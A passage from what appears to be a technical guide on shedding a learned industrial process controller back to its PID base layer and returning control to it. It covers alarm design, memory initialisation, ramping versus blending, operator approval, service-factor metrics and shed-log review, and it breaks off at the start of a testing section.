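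A learned policy that chooses only its next action has no plan to display, so it is more practical to show a projection of the plant under its current settings. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) uses a summary that lists the active alarm, the margin and time to each limit, recent trends, and a projection if nothing changes. A language model given this summary kept a plant within its limits in all 39 test episodes, compared with 24 for the basic controls alone. A reference controller also managed all 39, so the result doesn't show that the summary would help a person, but the summary contains most of what the operator needs.

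### How mode awareness fails

Mode awareness means knowing which controller is running each loop and what it will do next. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists hidden or unexpected modes and accidental deactivation among the ways automation can cause trouble for operators.

The simplest failure is an unannounced change. For example, Control reports that a fired heater's loop dropped to manual during a busy start-up and nobody noticed.

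Displays can also show the wrong mode. A shed with normal return leaves the target mode unchanged, so a screen that shows only the target looks normal throughout the fallback. The same screen misleads an operator who requests remote cascade again, because the label changes at once while the block may still be waiting for the handshake. The screen should show the actual mode prominently, with the target next to it whenever the two differ.

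A single on/off light for the learned controller on the overview screen can't show a partial shed, such as when three of the twelve loops have dropped out. ABB describes signals between a predictive controller and its DCS that indicate which PID loops will accept a setpoint and whether a loop's output has reached a limit. An engineer has to configure the screen to use these signals, for example to show "9 of 12" and to mark any loop that is in the right mode but has no valve travel left.

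### Alarm, alert or log entry?

exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* gives the definition that the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 share. An alarm is a sound or visible signal to the operator about a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A shed doesn't automatically qualify. The test is whether the operator has to act in time to avoid a consequence. exida's *Alarm Management* adds that a limit can trigger a control action or a log entry without being an alarm, so a watchdog can shed a controller without sounding one.

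Rockwell Automation sorts notifications by whether the operator must act and whether the situation is abnormal or expected. Applied to sheds, with some adjustment, this gives:

| Situation | Notification |
|---|---|
| An operator sheds the controller for a planned restart | Log entry |
| The network fails for four minutes in steady conditions and the loops return by themselves | Log entry, with a copy to the network engineer |
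| The server crashes, and the fallback is safe all shift but uses more energy | Alert |
| The inflow valve is in manual and the tank is filling | Alarm |
| The controller is ready to return and needs permission | Prompt |

Rockwell's grid treats an alert as information only. Under the 2016 ISA definition, which exida quotes, an alert requires assessment or action but doesn't meet the criteria for an alarm. The ISA definition suits sheds better, because under Rockwell's the controller could be off for three days without anyone having to find out why.

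Whether a shed should be an alert or an alarm can change while the fallback is in force. After the chilled-water shed at 05:00, for example, the ramp to 6 °C could wait until 07:00. If an operator has to start the ramp by hand and needs 15 minutes to get to it, the shed should be an alert at 05:00 and an alarm at 06:45. An alarm at 05:00 would sound almost two hours before the operator had to act, and the operator could forget about it in that time.

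IEC (2022) calls the two quantities in this decision the consequence threshold and the allowable response time. For the buffer tank, the threshold is the trip level, and the response time is the 75 minutes until the tank reaches it.

Shed alarms also need to be kept from repeating. A link that drops out every ten minutes would set off six alarms an hour. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests language models on faults in a chemical process, has 22 alarms that clear only once the measurement is a set distance back inside the threshold. A shed alarm can use a time delay in the same way. If it clears only after the learned controller has been in control for 15 minutes without interruption, the faulty link causes one alarm that stays on.

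*OperAItor* also points out that acknowledging an alarm doesn't change the process. If an operator silences the buffer-tank alarm at 14:01, the tank will still trip at 15:15, so the alarm should stay visible until the level stops rising.

### One alarm for twelve loops

If every loop has its own alarm for leaving its normal mode, the 14:00 shed sets off twelve alarms at once. EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from a British association of equipment users, treats fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. The shed would exceed that limit before any process alarm sounded.

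Control Global describes how the Worsley alumina refinery cut alarms in one area from 129 an hour to 11, partly by removing any that didn't require direct action. A single shed that raised twelve alarms would more than double the alarms in a typical hour there.

A better design has one alarm and a list:

1. The alarm covers the whole group, and its text and priority come from the most urgent loop. Here the text is "Close inflow valve to 40% by 15:15".
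2. The list behind it has all twelve loops with their actual modes, the settings in force and the time to the nearest limit, sorted by that time. The inflow is at the top.
3. The DCS suppresses a loop's own mode alarm only if the loop reaches its expected fallback mode within, say, 30 seconds.
4. Process alarms, such as a high level in the tank, still sound as usual.
5. If no loop on the list needs action, the same event appears as an alert.

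InTech's *Applying Alarm Management* (2019) lists this kind of designed suppression among the techniques in ISA's technical reports. The third step matters because suppressing every alarm would hide a failed handback. The inflow loop should be in manual because its meter has failed. But if the steam loop, which should be in automatic, also ends up in manual, it needs its own alarm.

### When a shed comes in the middle of an upset

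Sheds and upsets tend to happen together. If a feed pump trips, for example, several flows and temperatures soon leave their normal ranges, and the learned controller sheds because its inputs have failed their checks. The shed may be the tenth notification in a minute, and it's a result of the pump trip. First-out alarming, another technique that InTech lists, marks the first alarm in a group, so the operator starts with the pump.

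Operators under this pressure may acknowledge alarms just to stop the noise. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a control-room simulator study, treats acknowledging many alarms as a sign that the operator has a poor understanding of which one is critical. An operator can easily miss a shed notice this way and may then wait for corrections from a controller that is no longer running. The notice should therefore also appear as a fixed banner on the overview screen, where new alarms can't push it out of view. Alerts about lost energy savings can wait until the alarm rate has fallen.

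The most effective measure is probably to choose fallback settings that need no attention for the first half hour, so that an operator dealing with a tripped pump doesn't also have to deal with the shed.

### What happened when operators took over

*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a real handback to operators that went badly, at an air separation plant that supplies a steelworks in Nanjing. A predictive controller adjusted the plant's oxygen output automatically. After a faulty manual calibration, a key measurement read about 2.6% too low, and the controller responded to the false value. The operators didn't realize that its moves were wrong and switched it off only when the argon content in one column fell below 97% and set off an alarm. Their manual corrections were slow, and during the six-hour accident the argon content fell below 92%, the level at which the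 plant has to stop production.

A better message would have solved only part of this problem. A 5% change in oxygen output takes an operator 80 to 100 actions in 20 minutes, or one every 12 to 15 seconds. An operator who takes over halfway through has to keep up that pace across ten variables. A fallback that automatically took the plant to the nearest of its usual steady loads would probably have helped more.

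Yang and colleagues also tested two novices on three simulated load changes in which the controller started making wrong decisions. One novice had trained with a virtual instructor based on the controller, and the other with the plant's chief operator. The fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the errors began, almost four of the controller's half-minute cycles. The novice who trained with the virtual instructor took over sooner, but one person per group can't show which training is better. Much of the delay was probably spent detecting the errors, because the plant reacts slowly to a bad decision. An automatic shed with a clear message would remove that detection time.

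Researchers disagree about whether more automation makes people worse at taking over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated air traffic control task where automation sometimes failed to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Participants who had worked with less automation resolved these conflicts faster. In Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC*, a practitioner similarly warns that operators soon lose the feel for how far to move things once a predictive controller is out of service.

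Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, found little sign of this effect when they reanalysed nuclear simulator experiments. In one from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when it failed. The researchers identified 17 occasions on which operators had probably lost track of events, but did not find the expected drop in performance. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on how people handled failures. The 2002 result is weak evidence because the participants worked alone and didn't have to use the system, and the presentation describes them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

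None of these experiments examined control reverting from a learned controller to working PID loops. Ranjan and Kaisare's testbed comes closer. In it, a predictive controller writes temperature setpoints to PI loops while software logs every keystroke and click. Ranjan and Kaisare say few studies of this kind exist.

A plant can time its own operators instead. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a suitable simulator exercise, in which automatic pressure control fails and the operator has to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. *Managing the unexpected* divides the time for a similar task into the time to switch the valve to manual, the time to set it correctly, and the time for the pressure alarm to recover. For the buffer tank, the operator has to notice the alarm and set the valve within the 75 minutes.

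### Warning first or shedding at once

A warning gives the operator time to prepare, but it also leaves a suspect controller in charge for longer. In the reactor example, even with a check every minute, a five-minute warning would raise the required margin below the limit from 2 °C to 4.5 °C. If the reactor is only 3 °C below its limit, the DCS has to shed the controller without warning and notify the operator at the same moment.

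A handback without warning is less alarming in a plant than in a car, because the plant still has its PID loops to control it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a study in which 75% of drivers couldn't prevent a lane departure when the automation switched off without warning.

Warnings work better when there is time to spare, such as before a planned restart or when conditions are slowly becoming unfamiliar. O'Hara and colleagues recommend that automation degrade safely and that operators are told early enough to become more involved. With ten minutes' notice, an operator could check the fallback setpoints and reduce the buffer tank's inflow to 10 before the shed.

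The trigger for a warning has to be reasonably reliable. With the bursts of lost heartbeats described earlier, a warning after one missed heartbeat would appear about seven times a day, while a shed after three misses would happen about twice a day. Roughly three out of four warnings would lead to nothing, and operators would soon ignore them. The shed should also go ahead at the stated time even if nobody responds to the warning.

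## Putting the learned controller back in control

A restarted server can send heartbeats and plausible setpoints within a minute, but the learned controller may still not be ready to take over. Its memory may describe the plant as it was before the shed, and its first command may be far from the setpoint in force. Suppose the steam flow setpoint is at 68% under the base layer and the restarted controller calculates 58%. A careful return has seven steps:

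1. Confirm that the cause of the shed has gone.
2. Check the permissives, which are conditions that must all hold before a transfer. For example, every loop in the group can accept a remote setpoint, no trip is active, and the plant is well inside the recoverable region.
3. Refresh the inputs, including signal statuses and any limits that operators have changed in the meantime.
4. Initialize the controller's memory.
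5. Compare its proposed setpoint with the 68% in force for a few cycles, without sending it.
6. Transfer control through the usual handshake, starting from 68%.
7. Watch the plant until it has had time to respond.

The comparison has to come after the initialization, because a proposal based on stale memory does not reliably predict what the controller will do once it is in control.

### Has the cause really gone?

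Repairing an instrument can create a new fault if the learned controller has been compensating for the old one. In the trials with Trane, the controller set one chiller to 47 °F because the chiller's thermometer was inaccurate. If a technician had recalibrated the thermometer during a shed, the same setpoint would have delivered water 2 °F over the limit. Luo and colleagues retrained the model every day, but each day added only about 300 samples, so the model might not have unlearned the correction quickly. After an instrument repair, it's worth running the controller in shadow mode before putting it back in control.

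In the same trials, the controller had no permitted action in some control cycles. It had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on measurements, and some of these conflicted. Restarting the controller would not have helped. The team had to find the conflicting limits and work with Trane to fix them.

The base layer could also leave the controller with no permitted action. The controller generated candidate commands by stepping up or down from the previous command, and at one site it could set the chillers only between 40 and 52 °F. If a fallback left a chiller at 54 °F and the largest step were 1 °F, every candidate would be out of range, and the controller would hand back control in its first cycle. One permissive should therefore be that at least one permitted command is within one step of the current values.

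### Initializing a predictive controller

A predictive controller usually stores a disturbance estimate, which is how far the plant differs from its model. Suppose the model of the heated tank assumes a 20 °C room and predicts 60 °C at a 40% valve opening. During the shed the room cools to 15 °C, and the base layer opens the valve to 45% to hold 60 °C. The model predicts 65 °C at that opening, so the correct estimate is −5 °C. If the controller returns with its old estimate of zero, it cuts the valve to 40% and the tank starts cooling towards 55 °C.

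*ModelPredictiveControl.jl* (2024) describes a software package with a function that sets the estimates from the current plant input and output to make the transfer bumpless. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* similarly adjusts the estimated disturbance to keep the control signal constant. In the tank example, the −5 °C estimate is correct only if the temperature has settled. If the tank is still warming up, part of the gap is due to delay.

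The controller also needs a record of recent setpoint changes, including those made by the base layer. Suppose the controller can change the flow setpoint by at most 2 points per cycle. If the last value in its memory is the 62% it wrote before the crash, but the base layer has since moved the setpoint to 68%, its first command will be between 60% and 64%. That is a drop of at least 4 points, which exceeds the limit. The controller also needs this record because some effects of recent changes may not have reached the measurements yet.

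*Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) gives a procedure for closing the loop with a controller that stores past inputs and outputs. At each sample, the software sets the target equal to the current measurement and stores the command that the plant actually received. It repeats this until the memory is full, then closes the loop. If the measurement has stayed constant and the controller has integral action, the controller's first command equals the last one applied. The target then has to return to its real value gradually, because an abrupt change would cause the bump that the procedure is meant to prevent.

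Waiting for the memory to fill isn't always necessary. *A Minimum-Footprint Implementation of Discrete-Time ADRC* (2021) gives two ways to set the states of a disturbance-rejection controller. If there is time, the idle controller runs in tracking until its states settle. Otherwise, the software calculates them directly from the current measurement and command.

### Initializing a learned controller

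Some policies read a fixed window of recent history, such as the last twelve samples of temperature and valve position. The window has to contain the commands the plant received, not the ones the policy proposed while the base layer was in control. Suppose the base layer held the tank at 60 °C with the valve 40% open while the policy kept proposing 50%. If the history listed 50%, the tank would appear to be losing far more heat than usual, and the policy might open the valve further to compensate.

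Even a correct history can differ from those the policy saw in training. With five-minute samples, the twelve-sample window contains only base-layer commands when the policy regains control, and it takes an hour to fill with the policy's own. Running longer in shadow mode doesn't shorten that hour, because the base layer is still choosing the commands. The policy therefore needs either training on histories that include handovers or tight limits on its moves for the first hour.

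Starting a recurrent network's memory from zero is the simplest choice, but *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance* (2026) shows that it causes a transient in the output. In a test on synthetic data, the network's outputs stayed relatively far from the benchmark when training included this transient, but closely matched it when training ignored a burn-in phase of at least 12 steps at the start of each sequence.

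*Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) left open how a network should initialize its memory in use, when it no longer has the stored sequences from training. In a plant, software can initialize the memory from the DCS records, which usually contain everything the network needs. It can feed the recent record through the network, discard the outputs, and connect the network once its memory is up to date.

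*Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* used a similar method for its second switch. The researchers calculated the simplified controller's state from the measurements since the first switch, a period usually longer than the controllers' time scales. Published bumpless methods had not worked consistently in their simulation, possibly because their flow model was crude.

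Those controllers were linear, so their equations show how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. For a neural network, an engineer can replay the same record from two different starting states and see how long the outputs take to agree. This could take much longer than an hour. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) uses 160 steps of context for Atari games, which would be more than 13 hours of five-minute samples. It also discusses storing and reusing the network's state. In a plant, restoring the state saved when conventional control took over would make sense only after a short outage.

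If the controller also learns while it runs, it should normally stop learning during a shed. Landau and colleagues warn against adapting when all the signals are constant, because such data can't improve the estimates and a constant disturbance may make them drift. A base layer produces this kind of data when it holds every setpoint constant.

### Ramping or blending

The learned controller now has to move the setpoint from 68% to 58%. With a ramp, it starts at the current setpoint, and the interface software limits the size of each move. Closing the 10-point gap over ten five-minute cycles takes one point per cycle, so the setpoint reaches 58% on the tenth move, 45 minutes after the first.

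Blending instead mixes the two controllers' commands:

$$u = (1-w)\,u_{\text{base}} + w\,u_{\text{learned}}$$

The weight *w* rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the two commands stay at 68% and 58%, the result is the same ten one-point moves.

A blend and a ramp give different results when the base layer's command changes. In the earlier example with a steady 1.5-point temperature error, the temperature loop raises its output by 0.3 points a minute, or 1.5 points per cycle. Halfway through the blend, half of that increase reaches the plant and cancels three-quarters of the planned one-point move. In a ramp, the temperature loop is already idle and tracking, so it can't counteract the learned controller. A ramp is therefore usually the better choice for a single setpoint.

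### When the middle is worse than either end

When a command includes several settings, a blend of two acceptable commands can be unacceptable. Suppose water returns to a chiller at 14 °C, and the chiller can remove at most 2,000 kW of heat.

| Command | Water flow | Supply temperature | Cooling required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base layer | 100 kg/s | 10 °C | 1,676 kW |
| Learned controller | 40 kg/s | 4 °C | 1,676 kW |
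| Equal blend | 70 kg/s | 7 °C | 2,053 kW |

Each original command is within the chiller's capacity, but the blend exceeds it because cooling depends on flow times the temperature difference. Ramping both settings in proportion doesn't avoid this problem, because the ramp passes through the same point.

Equipment that is either on or off causes similar trouble. If the base layer runs two condenser pumps at a total of 3,000 gallons a minute and the learned controller chooses one pump at 1,500, an equal blend calls for one and a half pumps at 2,250. Rounding down to one pump would put the flow above that pump's maximum of 1,800. The software therefore has to check each intermediate set of commands as a whole, or change the settings in a tested order, as it does when switching to the fallback.

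Sending only complete commands from one controller or the other also avoids mixtures. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) does this during training. An existing controller takes over whenever a learned measure of progress fails its test, and a schedule gradually shifts decisions to the neural network. This works if switching does little harm, but in a chiller plant, alternating between one-pump and two-pump commands would keep starting and stopping a pump.

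### A simulation of repeated returns

Leister and Koeln (2024), in *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems*, measured the effect of repeated handovers in a simulated aircraft fuel-cooling system. Every 100 seconds, a predictive controller searches for a new plan that keeps the system within its limits despite disturbances. If it can't find one, it follows its last valid plan and uses feedback to correct deviations. The researchers forced this fallback on and off every 500 seconds during a 10,000-second run.

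The cost function combined cooling effort with changes in the commands and was scaled so that another version of the controller scored 1. The controller scored 1.002 without fallback, 1.008 with alternation and 1.520 with fallback only. Switching to the fallback was generally smooth because the fallback continued a plan from the previous step. Switching back could be abrupt because the new plan could be quite different, even though the controller already penalized changes from the previous command. The plant's strong damping kept the resulting oscillations small.

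The cost of 1.008 under alternation probably doesn't carry over to a learned controller with a conventional base layer. If cost rose in proportion to time in fallback, spending half the time there would give about 1.26. Alternation did much better, probably because each fallback period began with a fresh, optimized plan. The fallback-only run had to follow its initial plan throughout, and that plan only had to satisfy the limits. PID loops with stored setpoints are more like the fallback-only run. The abrupt returns are more relevant to a plant, because any controller that recalculates its best command after an absence can cause them. A penalty on large moves may not prevent them, so each move during the return needs a firm limit.

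### Automatic return or operator approval

In the trials with Trane, the building's rules were in control by default. The learned controller could send recommendations, but the building accepted them only after an operator turned on a switch. Luo and colleagues list two reasons for removing the controller automatically: it broke a constraint by more than the tolerable amount, or it failed to produce any action because of a bug or conflicting constraints. The research team or the building-controls provider could also remove it by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual removal, Trane had to turn the switch on again. Luo and colleagues don't say whether automatic removals also required this.

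Removing the controller also helped the team diagnose data faults. The team's checks caught many missing or implausible sensor readings, and the software could fill short gaps from recent values. People found other faults only when they watched the controller's performance closely or noticed that it had been removed from control. If it had returned automatically a few minutes later, they could have missed the removal, so every removal needs a log entry with its cause.

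Some designs return control without asking anyone. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) decides at each step whether to run the learned policy or the fallback, and aims to keep the fallback's guarantee of reaching its goal. Whether that is acceptable in a plant depends mostly on why control was lost:

| Cause of the shed | Evidence that it has gone | Sensible approval |
|---|---|---|
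| Network outage | Ten minutes of unbroken heartbeats | Automatic |
| Server restart | Correct model loaded and memory refilled | Automatic, once |
| Failed sensor | The repaired reading agrees with another measurement | Operator |
| No permitted action | An engineer has found the conflicting limits | Engineer, then operator |
| Unreasonable commands | The corrected controller gives sensible commands on the same record | Engineer, then operator |

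An operator can judge whether the plant is ready, for example because maintenance has finished and no large load change is due, but nobody can tell by inspection whether a recurrent network's memory is correct. Software should therefore complete the first five steps before requesting approval, and show the operator the proposed setpoints next to the current ones.

Automatic returns also need a limit on repeated attempts. Suppose a faulty controller raises the buffer tank's inflow to 12 cubic metres an hour and sheds to the fallback again after ten minutes. The fallback reduces the inflow to 10, which stops the level rising but doesn't drain the tank. Each attempt adds a third of a cubic metre, so nine attempts use up the tank's 3 cubic metres of room, although none looks serious by itself.

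A reasonable rule would allow one automatic return after the fallback's dwell time and a second after an hour, then require an operator for any further return. The count of automatic returns should reset only after about a day of normal running. If it resets at every successful transfer, a controller that always fails ten minutes later never reaches the limit.

### The first hours after the return

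The watch period has to be long enough for the plant to respond. The heated tank has a 30-minute time constant, so it needs a watch period of about two hours. Luo and colleagues discarded the same amount of data after each daily exchange of control. Plant staff who want to know how smoothly control returns to the learned controller should keep the data from those two hours and analyse it separately.

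During this period, the base layer should keep its fallback settings ready, and the checks on the learned controller's commands should be stricter than usual. Exploration should be off. The controller in the Trane trials tried a promising but uncertain action in 5% of cycles to learn from the result. At that rate, there is a 46% chance of at least one such action in the first hour. If the plant then behaves oddly, nobody can easily tell whether the experiment, the initialization or the original fault caused it.

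## Service factor and unnecessary shedding

Every shed takes the learned controller out of use until an operator or the interface software puts it back. The usual measure of what this costs is the service factor, the share of available time in which the controller is actually in control. With *n* sheds a day and an average absence of *τ* minutes, it is

$$1 - \frac{n\tau}{1440}$$

A controller that sheds three times a day and stays out for 40 minutes each time is out of service for two hours, which gives a service factor of 91.7%. Halving either the time out or the number of sheds raises this to 95.8%, but the risks differ. Shortening the time out leaves every check as strict as before, provided nobody skips the steps of a careful return. Fewer sheds mean fewer handovers, which is good, but the cause could be either a repaired network link or a loosened check.

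The average also doesn't show how the time was lost. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015) warn in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that an operator who turns a controller off may leave it off for the rest of the shift. If this happens once a week, two hours into a 12-hour shift, the controller loses ten hours of service, compared with 14 hours for all 21 ordinary sheds in that week.

### One controller, three scores

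Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls* defines service factor as the percentage of time a controller is on. A patent, *Performance monitoring of advanced process control systems*, instead defines it as the number of variables the controller is adjusting divided by the number available to it. A stricter version counts only the variables that are free to move.

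Suppose a controller writes setpoints to twelve loops and has the three sheds above. Operators have kept three of the loops out of its control all day and set the limits on five others so tightly that their setpoints can't move.

| What counts as in service | Loops counted while the controller is on | Service factor |
|---|---|---|
| Controller switched on | 12 of 12 | 91.7% |
| Variables active | 9 of 12 | 68.8% |
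| Variables free to move | 4 of 12 | 30.6% |

The third definition can also mislead, although it seems the most accurate, because an optimizing controller is supposed to push the plant against its limits. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) examined a refinery's predictive controller that adjusts ten variables. At the operating point the paper describes in detail, two of the ten were at a limit, so the score would be 80%. Both limits were the original design values. Operators had tightened three other limits that were restricting the controller, but the score ignores them because they were all on measured quantities such as temperatures or flows.

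It's more useful to count the tightened limits currently restricting the controller. Vargan and colleagues rank these by cost. Over the 48 hours they studied, an operator restored one of three limits after 12 hours, and the researchers recommended a closer look at the other two.

Whatever the definition, the calculation should use the actual mode of each loop. AIChE describes a spreadsheet method for base-layer loops that scores each logged minute as 1 if the loop is in use and 0 if it is in manual or only tracking. The service factor is the average of these scores. AIChE considers anything above 90% good, but a controller that sheds three times every day could still exceed that.

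### What the surveys found

Most published figures are old, and most come from companies that sell software or advice. *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006), by David Shook, chief technical officer of the software vendor Matrikon, includes several industry figures. The second part of the series, *Ethylene plant uses best practices to improve controller performance* (2006), covers one controller at a Nova Chemicals plant in Alberta. *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials*, from the consultancy McKinsey, gives a much lower figure. All three articles concern conventional advanced control, mainly predictive controllers.

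| Figure | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shell survey, cited from a 2002 article by Oil & Gas Journal | Not stated | Average uptime 86% |
| Solomon study, cited from the same article | Ethylene plants, number not stated | Average uptime 77% |
| Typical fate of predictive controllers, Oil & Gas Journal | Not stated | 25% fail within months, another 40% within about three years |
| Nova Chemicals, Oil & Gas Journal | One controller, one month | On all day for 2 days, about a third of the day for 5 others |
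| McKinsey | Not stated | In some cases, under 10% of installed controllers "activated or optimized" |

Neither the Shell nor the Solomon figure comes with a definition of uptime. McKinsey's figure can't be compared with them, because a controller that runs all day but is badly tuned might not count toward it. *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing*, a page by Mipac, which works on such systems, repeats McKinsey's 10%, so the two pages are one piece of evidence.

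The failure rates may have a similar problem. *Control* reports that about 65% of projects without regular model maintenance are turned off in their second and third years. That is the sum of 25% and 40%, so the figures could share an origin, even though the 65% describes neglected controllers and the other two describe controllers in general.

Recent average service factors are hard to find. Forbes and colleagues say that Saudi Aramco monitors over 100 predictive controllers at 20 facilities, but they don't publish an average. Vargan and colleagues measured the effect of limits, not uptime. The Trane trials don't give a useful average for learned controllers, because Luo and colleagues alternated controllers daily, which capped the learned controller's time in control at about half, however well it worked.

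### Why controllers end up switched off

The Nova controller would have had a service factor of about 12% if it had been off for the rest of a 30-day month. Oil & Gas Journal suggests it probably ran during day shifts, while engineers were present. Even then, it was only about half as fast as designed. The main fault was in the base layer, where the feed valve stuck and its flow loop took 7 minutes to settle instead of 1.5. Limits were not a significant problem.

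In *Switching off*, the consultant Howard Boder describes a refinery optimizer that had been off for quite a while. Operators had gradually tightened most of its limits until it had nothing left to adjust. Boder says this is the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. He also lists untrained shifts, missing constraints and models that no longer fit the plant. Oil & Gas Journal adds faulty analysers and badly tuned loops. Neither source gives the share of cases due to each cause, and both mostly describe controllers being switched off by hand, so plant staff have to find the causes of automatic sheds in their own log.

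The size of the controller also affects its service factor. Boder notes that operators tend to switch off an entire large controller instead of isolating the part with the problem. Ford (2009) writes in *APC — Productivity Tool or Shelfware?* that predictive controllers don't degrade gracefully and are either on or off. Suppose each of twelve loops has a fault once every four days, which gives the three sheds a day, and any fault sheds the whole controller for 40 minutes. If four independent groups of three loops shed separately, each group is out for an average of 30 minutes a day, and the average loop's service factor rises from 91.7% to 97.9% with no change to any check.

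### What nuisance sheds do to operators

A nuisance shed directly causes perhaps 40 minutes of slightly worse operation, but people's reactions to it do more harm.

Some operators stop putting the controller back in service. Mipac describes how bad instrument data erodes operators' trust, so that they first override the system and then switch it off. Others ask an engineer to widen the threshold. If someone extends the heartbeat timeout to ten minutes on the reactor that had only three minutes to spare, the next real failure takes the temperature 3.5 °C over the limit. An operator could also bypass the check.

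Operators may also tighten the controller's limits to prevent surprising actions, but this can cause more of the sheds that annoyed people in the first place. Valmet's *Measuring multivariable controller performance* warns that some limit changes create conditions the controller can't satisfy. A learned controller like the one in the Trane trials would then have no permitted action and would shed again.

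### Hours in control are not the same as value

Some companies treat time in control as evidence of value. Chemical Processing's *You Get What You Measure* (2017) reports that more than one operating company pays plant staff bonuses based on the hours its advanced controllers run. There is a reasonable case for this, since a controller that is off provides no value, the hours are easy to count, and even an imperfect controller may provide some value. McKinsey similarly treats utilization below 80% as a sign of untapped value.

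According to the same Chemical Processing article, the bonuses lead operators to press the person responsible for tuning until the controller stops causing them trouble. The controller can then stay on with almost no room to move, or work as a set of ordinary single loops despite its complexity. Dhaliwal's *Making APC Work* also warns that a controller can be online yet deliver little benefit, and that uptime targets can draw attention away from performance.

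The critics have the better argument, particularly for learned controllers. A low service factor is a reliable sign that something is wrong, but anyone can get a high one by removing the checks. Rosenthal's language model had a service factor of 100% while drifting off specification.

In the Control Engineering article *Understanding multi-variable control (and industry's missing advance process control metric)*, Allan Kern (2020) proposes measuring how much the controller moves the variables it adjusts. Kern also suggests counting the setpoint, output and mode changes that operators make by hand, and listing the 25 loops with the most changes. These counts expose a controller that is officially on while operators do its work. Kern sells control software and could benefit from a long list of loops to install it on, but the counts are easy to collect and hard to fake. The movement measure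 is weaker, because a learned controller that oscillates also moves its setpoints constantly. Measuring the controller's value requires comparing it with the base layer under similar conditions.

Locking the limits would make the service factor more reliable. Boder describes two policies. Most plants let operators change limits and drop variables freely, while a few let them change only essential limits and turn the controller on or off. Under the second policy, an operator who dislikes the controller has to switch it off, which lowers the service factor and forces engineers to deal with the problem. The drawback is that good operators lose some freedom to improve things. For a learned controller, a sensible compromise is to let operators change the ordinary operating limits but lock the shed thresholds.

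### Reviewing the shed log

A useful log entry records the trigger, the value that set it off, the distance to the nearest plant limit, and the times of the shed and the return. The learned controller should also keep running in shadow mode after the shed where possible, so that the log shows what it would have done. An engineer can then put each shed into one of three classes:

- **Needed:** continued control would have broken a limit or relied on false data.
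- **Unnecessary:** the fault cleared before the plant needed a new setpoint, and the shadow commands stayed reasonable.
- **Late:** the plant broke a limit before the base layer could recover it, or an operator had to step in first.

A shed should count as needed when the case is doubtful. Judging sheds in hindsight also somewhat understates how well the check performed. If a link fails for four minutes and the timeout is three, the shed looks unnecessary afterwards, but nothing at the three-minute mark could have shown that the link was about to return.

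The log does not record sheds that should have happened but didn't. Kern's count of interventions helps identify them, because when operators make a burst of manual corrections or switch the controller off, the checks have often missed a fault.

Suppose a month at the reactor produces 90 entries, or three a day:

| Trigger | Needed | Unnecessary | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat, three-minute timeout | 6 | 48 | 0 |
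| Jump in a measurement | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Unreasonable command | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Operator switched it off first | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Even if every check were perfect, the 26 needed and late entries would still take 40 minutes each, which limits the service factor to 97.6%. Reaching 99% would require either fewer faults or weaker checks.

Fixing the cause of unnecessary sheds comes before changing the shed thresholds. Studebaker's *RTO pulls profit from polyethylene* describes a plant whose staff trace each problem to a valve, an instrument or the controller, then log, track and correct it. If all 16 unnecessary jump sheds at the reactor followed sensor recalibrations, the remedy would be to shed the controller deliberately before the technician starts work, without changing the jump threshold.

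If nobody can repair the network link, the engineer can test a longer heartbeat timeout against the log. For example, a five-minute timeout might have avoided 40 of the 48 unnecessary sheds, and a four-minute timeout 30. The engineer then replays the six sheds that were needed. With the temperature rising at 0.5 °C a minute, the reactor must be at least 4 °C below the limit when the last heartbeat arrives for a five-minute timeout, or 3.5 °C below for a four-minute one. In one of the six cases it was only 3.6 °C below. It would have exceeded the limit by 0.4 °C with the five-minute timeout and stayed 0.1 °C below it with the four-minute one, a margin smaller than the error from a slow thermometer.

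The four-minute timeout raises the service factor to 94.4%. An automatic return that cuts the 48 absences from 40 minutes to 15 gives the same figure without changing the timeout. The automatic return is the safer change, although the cap on repeated returns would need an exception for link failures.

Six real faults are also too few to justify loosening a check. The engineer should add older incidents and simulated faults to the replay. Even if the new threshold catches 30 out of 30 such faults, its true miss rate could still be about 10%.

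Thresholds should change one at a time because the checks overlap. A frozen server might trip both the heartbeat timer and the calculation timer. If an engineer tests a longer setting for each timer while the other stays at its old value, both tests pass because the unchanged timer still catches the fault. If both longer settings then go into service, the shed could come too late.

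## Testing the fallback path before and during service

Replaying past sheds against a new timeout checks the timing calculation, but only a test on the equipment can show whether the DCS will drop a loop to the right mode. That test needs to cover the whole sequence, from the trigger to the return to supervisory control.

### From simulator to running plant

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners in several other countries. It recommends testing first on infrastructure built for that purpose, then on realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. It also recommends setting thresholds at which a plant defaults to non-AI control. It doesn't specify which faults to test, the pass marks or the test intervals, so an engineer has to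 decide these.

For a learned controller that writes setpoints, the order could look like this:

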